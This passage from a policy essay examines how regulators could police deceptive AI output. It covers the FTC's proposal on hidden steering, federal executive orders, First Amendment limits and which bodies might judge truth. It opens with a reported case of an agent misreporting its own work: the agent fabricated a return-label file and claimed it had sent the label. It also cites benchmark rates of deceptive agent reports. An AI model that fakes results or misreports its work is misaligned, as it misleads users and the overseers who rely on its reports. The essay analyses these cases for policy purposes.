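In one task, a user asked an agent to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created its own text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent's action log contained both the failure and the report, so an investigator could prove that the report was misleading without knowing what the agent believed.

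Zhang and colleagues count three kinds of misleading report: false claims that conflict with the log, omissions of important facts that the agent had already seen, and evasive wording about a known problem. Their test covers omissions, which MASK leaves out. An agent that fails and reports the failure has not deceived anyone. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5 produced no reports judged deceptive, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced such reports in about 25% of runs. A language model judged the reports, so a regulator would want people to confirm its judgements before imposing a penalty.

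This kind of proof requires companies to keep logs, and it works best when a system acts or looks things up. If a chatbot answers a history question from memory, no log shows what information it had. This proof also helps little when a model conceals something from its own developer, the concern behind California's SB 53, because the model may leave no record of what it is hiding.

An effects test would also cover honest mistakes. That is reasonable if the remedy is a refund or a correction, since the customer loses the same amount whether or not the mistake was honest. For a large fine, the law could require evidence that the company's choices made the falsehood more likely. An investigator could send a chatbot 1,000 refund requests under the company's instructions and another 1,000 under neutral ones. If it wrongly refused 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, that would be strong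 evidence that the company's instructions caused the difference, even if they never told the chatbot to lie.

Investigators could also ask for the company's training records, to see which answers it rewarded, whether it tested for lying and what it did about the results. The false report about the return label scored higher for completing the task than the honest one, so a developer that trained agents on such scores alone would be rewarding deception. But in small training experiments with KnownLieBench, rewarding the company's preferred outcome did not significantly increase lying, while training for honesty significantly reduced it. A regulator should therefore have to show that a training choice affected the answers, not just that the reward was questionable.

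A company's own tests can provide some of this evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as the rate at which the model lies, measures it with MASK and says that honesty training lowers it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company had earlier set itself a limit of 50% for dishonesty and, a week after publishing it, announced the release of a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use that model widely as a general assistant. That may be fair for a coding tool, but if the model later misled a retailer's customers, xAI could hardly argue that it had not known of the risk.

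Regulators would have to look for deception themselves, because the people a chatbot misleads may not notice. In KnownLieBench, simulated customers who started with little trust in the chatbot detected 72% of the lies told by the models that lied most, while those who started with a lot of trust detected only 32%. Real customers may behave differently, but a regulator that relied on complaints would probably hear less about deception by the chatbots people trust most.

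## Who would decide what is true?

Whoever judges whether a chatbot's answers are true must decide what counts as true, which gives them some control over what millions of people read. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the body that enforces a truthfulness standard, for instance by appointing sympathetic judges, and use it for propaganda or censorship. Honest judges could also cause harm by treating a mistaken belief as settled, such as the World Health Organization's advice in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne.

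These dangers can reinforce each other. Suppose political appointees rule that a true claim is false. Later judges may follow the ruling as precedent, or rely on AI evaluators that the appointees certified as truthful, so the error could outlast the government that caused it. Controls on AI could also spread to people, for example if everyone came to expect a speaker's AI assistant to vouch for what the speaker says.

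To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues would penalise only flagrant falsehoods and leave room for reasonable disagreement. An AI system could express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. For example, it could say that the official evaluators would probably judge its next claim false, and that it is making the claim so that they can reconsider. Evaluators would base their rulings on evidence rather than precedent, and change them when the evidence changed. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but more likely that some group captures at least one.

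These safeguards work better against honest mistakes than against bad faith, because a captured body can label any claim it dislikes a flagrant falsehood. The rule on caveats is probably the most useful, since outsiders can see when evaluators break it by punishing a company because its chatbot openly and tentatively disagreed with them.

In the United States, the question of who decides what is true has quickly become political. Since 2025, the federal government has pursued truthful AI mainly to fight what it regards as left-wing bias.

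### "Truth-seeking" models for federal agencies

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. A "truth-seeking" model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model does not slant its answers towards "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

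The order's leading example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, an apparent reference to Google's Gemini in early 2024. Few people would call those images historically accurate. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideas it objects to, and researchers study both empirically. A model that accurately summarised experiments on racial discrimination in hiring would satisfy the first principle, but an official could accuse it of violating the second.

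In memo M-26-04, issued that December, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. To judge compliance, they rely largely on documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a "model card" describing the system. They must also give staff a way to report answers that seem to breach the principles. The memo sets no maximum error rate.

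In practice, the truth-seeking requirement is mostly a duty to disclose. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the order lets vendors comply by revealing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it before each conversation. An agency can read those instructions without deciding whether systemic racism exists.

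### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, reaches beyond government purchasing and aims to limit state regulation of AI. It told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act on the grounds that it could "force AI models to produce false results". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the FTC had 90 days to respond. The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, more than three months late.

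The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the agency's 1983 test for deception to the way companies design their models. The argument has six steps:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
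2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers that serve their own aims.
3. A company that steers its system towards some other aim, without saying so, is likely to deceive them. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC's examples include adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.
4. Hallucinations that result from technical limits are not deceptive in themselves, although a company can deceive people by misstating how often they happen.
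5. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough.
6. Obeying a state law is no defence, and federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

Air Canada's false refund answer would not breach this standard unless somebody had designed the chatbot to discourage refunds. A tool that ranks job applicants is closer to what the FTC has in mind. Suppose an employer buys one to predict which applicants will sell the most, and the developer has adjusted the scores, without telling the employer, so that men and women score equally well. The FTC could argue that the employer paid for a sales prediction and got something else. The developer could keep the adjustment if it clearly told the employer about it.

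The proposal therefore works more like a duty to disclose than a duty to give true answers. The difficulty is deciding which choices count as steering.

The FTC's consultation closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, listed processing the responses as the next stage, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final policy statement since. Even a final statement would carry limited weight. The law firm BCLP calls policy statements the least binding of the FTC's tools and notes that the agency did not seek comment on earlier ones.

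Colorado has meanwhile replaced its law. The original 2024 Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Its 2026 replacement, S.B. 26-189, puts more emphasis on disclosure. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the original rules as already repealed when the FTC made them its main example. The FTC also objects to the new law, because it might still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. But the new law had not taken effect by the end of July, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), so it could not have forced anyone to change a truthful output by then.

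### Does "accurate" have a fixed meaning?

The three digital rights groups deny that a model has an original, accurate version for someone to interfere with, though the phrase "truthful outputs" suggests one. After pretraining alone, a model may ramble without answering the question. To make it useful, developers train it further, often by asking people which of its answers they prefer. Somebody has to choose those people and tell them what a good answer looks like, including on abortion or immigration. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, also argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

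This is a strong objection to any duty to give the "best output", but it doesn't show that individual facts can't be checked. A newspaper also depends on editorial choices, and it can still print the wrong date for an election. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate. They think accuracy is easy to understand for an AI system that diagnoses disease, because testers can compare its results with known diagnoses. It is harder to define for a tool that evaluates job applicants, and they consider it incoherent as a description of a language model's behaviour as a whole.

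Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy office, suggests a narrower theory in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He would limit it to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named, or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. The FTC would then not judge whether advice about a marriage, for example, was the best available.

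A related dispute is whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate. It can make a system more or less accurate, as the tool for ranking sales applicants shows. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool, which learned from managers' ratings of past staff, predicts that 60 of the men and 40 of the women will meet their sales target. The developer then changes it to approve 50 of each. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the managers' ratings were fair.

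| | The ratings were fair | The ratings undervalued women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would really meet the target | 60 men, 40 women | 50 men, 50 women |
| Wrong predictions before the change | 0 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Wrong predictions after the change | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Agreement with the managers' ratings | Falls from 100% to 90% | Falls from 100% to 90% |

The second column assumes that the correction finds the right people, which a real correction would do only in part. The change makes the tool worse at its job in the first case, as the FTC fears, but better in the second. An auditor who had only the managers' ratings would see the same fall in both cases, and might accuse a developer that had removed an error of suppressing accuracy. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would need a separate measure of performance, such as actual sales.

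Correcting for bias can make an AI system's output less accurate or more accurate. An attempt at diversity made Gemini's images of Vikings less accurate. But the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cites a study in which an image generator showed some groups in certain jobs less often than they really hold them, so a correction would have made its images more accurate. The Committee also notes that some facial recognition systems make more mistakes with women and with Black and Asian people. The FTC acted on that problem in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to test the accuracy of a system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

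### Support and criticism

The best argument for the proposal is that hidden steering deprives people of a choice they would want to make. Sayyed, who criticises most of the FTC's reasoning, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had a different aim. He also supports the disclosure rule and treating hallucinations separately.

In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step. It asks the FTC to go further and require a label on answers that rely heavily on the state media of hostile governments. It argues that such media are overrepresented in chatbots' answers because they publish a great deal and are free to read. Someone would have to decide which governments are hostile and how much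 reliance is "heavy", though no one would have to rule on whether the sources were right.

Other commenters also dislike state AI laws but disagree with the FTC's remedy. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues that companies cannot build fifty versions of the same chatbot, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. R Street wants Congress to fix this and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that state laws raise free-speech problems and also urges the FTC to show restraint.

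A more damaging criticism is that the FTC applies its principle to only one political side. Sayyed points out that the FTC's examples of improper aims include equity, avoiding unequal effects on different groups, and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. But when an undisclosed safety rule blocks a request, the user also doesn't get what they asked for. Most users may well expect safety rules and not equity goals, but the FTC would need evidence of that.

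The FTC offers little evidence. It relies on a report that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed observes, this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about a model's training. Under the 1983 test, the agency usually needs surveys or similar evidence when an advertisement's implied meaning isn't obvious, and it treats vague boasts such as "thinking partner" as claims nobody takes literally. Its evidence that companies distort facts was one news report about an employee's remarks.

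EPIC, a privacy group, counters that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a model that follows those laws meets that expectation. This seems right for a loan applicant in Colorado, but it is less convincing for a customer in Texas who receives answers shaped by a Colorado law they have never heard of.

The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is weaker still. Sayyed notes that a company deceives when what it says about its product doesn't match what the product does. The developer of the hiring tool could therefore satisfy both governments by adjusting the tool's scores to comply with Colorado law and telling the employer it had done so. If a state forced a company to change a model's opinions, the company could challenge the law directly on free-speech grounds. Arnold & Porter describes one remaining argument for the FTC. Courts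 sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could comply with both, and the FTC might argue that state pressure leads to changes too complicated to disclose properly.

### What the First Amendment allows

American law gives the government no general power to punish falsehood. In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made such lies a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the Act down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The leading opinion said that governments may punish false statements in settings such as fraud, perjury and defamation, but that allowing them to punish falsehood alone would create "a broad censorial power". Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another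 benefit.

Alvarez poses a problem for Evans and colleagues' standard, which deliberately ignores whether a falsehood did any harm. If the ruling protects AI output as it protects a person's speech, courts would probably strike down a law against all negligent falsehoods by chatbots. A ban on false claims about refunds or medical licences would be much more likely to survive, because it resembles the fraud laws that the Court left in place.

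Whether AI output is protected speech is unsettled. The three digital rights groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social network's choices about which posts to display as the company's own expression. They argue that a developer makes similar choices when it trains a model. But the case did not concern chatbots, and in a separate opinion Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether the same protection applies when a company hands such choices to a language model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

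The Supreme Court has long protected people's freedom to receive information, so a law that stops a chatbot from discussing a subject could violate its users' rights even if the chatbot and its developer had none.

Free-speech protection also depends on how an AI system is used. The ACLU (2026) observes that some uses of AI models involve protected speech and others do not. A program that writes a political essay is easier to defend on free-speech grounds than one that rejects loan applications. Commercial speech gets less protection, and misleading advertising gets none. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, explains that the FTC has generally avoided constitutional problems by keeping to commercial matters. An airline's chatbot acts as an advertisement or a sales assistant when it describes the airline's own fares, but most answers about history don't sell anything.

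The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating what companies promise about their chatbots, not the chatbots' answers. That defence works for a specific promise. If a company advertises that its model never favours a political party, but instructs the model to favour one, the advertisement is false. The three digital rights groups object that the FTC goes further. Normally a company that makes a false claim has to stop making it. Under the proposal, they argue, a company would have to rebuild its model to match the FTC's reading of a slogan or publish a disclaimer. They compare this to a federal agency deciding which newspapers had let ideology override accuracy and requiring those newspapers to print a warning.

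The Constitution also limits compulsory disclaimers. The government can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A developer could probably be required to publish a factual description of its training data, but requiring it to say that it had put ideology before accuracy would force it to admit something it may dispute. The groups suggest making companies publish their system prompts, since the text already exists and nobody has to agree on how to describe it. In a study they cite, 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. But a company can still steer a model through training without leaving any sign of it in the prompt.

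Different rules apply when the government is buying. A federal agency can refuse a model that writes poor legal summaries and choose the tone and outlook of a chatbot that speaks on its behalf. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep selling its model to everyone else. It can't avoid a consumer protection law that way, because the law covers all its customers. The groups therefore think the 2025 procurement order may well be lawful for models the government uses, but that the FTC's proposal is not lawful for models the public uses.

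The line is less clear in practice, because a company may adjust the model everybody uses to avoid the expense of training a separate one for federal staff. The law also limits what the government can demand in exchange for money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require groups to accept an official policy on prostitution in order to receive AIDS funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A contract covering the answers federal employees receive is easier to defend in court than one controlling what the vendor's public chatbot may say.

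### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Officials can treat a political judgement as a factual error, as one state inquiry shows. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some chatbots put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting biased answers as neutral fact, and demanded internal records about how they shape what their chatbots say. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

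Examiners could check many facts behind such a ranking, including that Trump moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and that he dined with the Holocaust denier Nick Fuentes. But they could not look up how much each fact should count, or whether policy towards Israel belongs in a ranking on antisemitism at all. There is no correct order, though a chatbot can still get the facts wrong or state its ranking with far too much confidence.

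Bailey's theory closely resembles the one the FTC proposed a year later. It would have been reasonable if he had found an instruction for a model to rank Trump last, since that would be hidden steering. The ranking alone is poor evidence of such an instruction, because a model can pick up a political slant from its training text.

No finding against the companies appears to have followed, but an inquiry can influence them without one. Answering a demand for records is expensive, and a company can avoid the expense by training its chatbot not to compare politicians, or to describe those in office more favorably. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, so it sent distributors notices that listed titles it found objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The distributors stopped selling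 the books, and the Court held that the commission's actions were censorship. The three digital rights groups cite the case against the FTC, whose statement would not be binding either.

### Choosing a judge

No institution is well suited to every dispute about what an AI system has said. The table compares four candidates.

| Judge | Main strength | Main danger | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
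| Government agency | Can demand internal records before anyone sues | Political leaders may direct it | Did the company hide an instruction to favour its own products? |
| Court | Hears both sides and allows appeals | Slow, and sees only the disputes people bring | Did the chatbot falsely accuse this person of a crime? |
| Independent certifier | Can specialise and test at scale | May go easy on the companies that pay it | How often does the chatbot misstate voting deadlines? |
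| Public deliberation | Brings in people who disagree | A majority can be wrong about facts | How should the chatbot present the debate on assisted dying? |

An agency has the best access to evidence of steering, but the FTC's recent history shows how exposed it can be to political pressure. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and the remaining commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. In the FTC's announcement (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The three digital rights groups add that a later commission could use the same power against chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccine safety. China's ban on "fake and harmful information" carries the same danger with fewer checks. In the United States, Congress can intervene. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes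 how Congress curbed the FTC's powers after the agency proposed in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children.

Courts are harder to direct, and they decide questions of truth every day. Their rulings are usually narrow. The Munich order against Google, for example, covered particular statements about two companies and left everyone free to argue about subscription scams in general. This limits the damage if a judge is wrong. But judges rely on precedent, and Evans and colleagues want truth evaluators to avoid doing so. A court also could not review even a small fraction of what chatbots say in a day.

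A certifier could handle the volume by testing chatbots against published records. Evans and colleagues suggest that a government might set the standard and license private certifiers to compete at enforcing it. The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many of the top ratings proved worthless. A regulator could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund. It could also limit them to questions with published answers, so that anyone could check their results.

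Public deliberation suits disputes that have no established answer. Wachter and colleagues want members of the public to help decide how AI models handle contentious subjects. A panel chosen by lot would be harder to pack than a commission of appointees, but it should not vote on questions of fact. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, takes another approach. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. One party's supporters therefore cannot publish a note by outnumbering the other's, but many notes on the most divisive subjects, including accurate ones, never appear.
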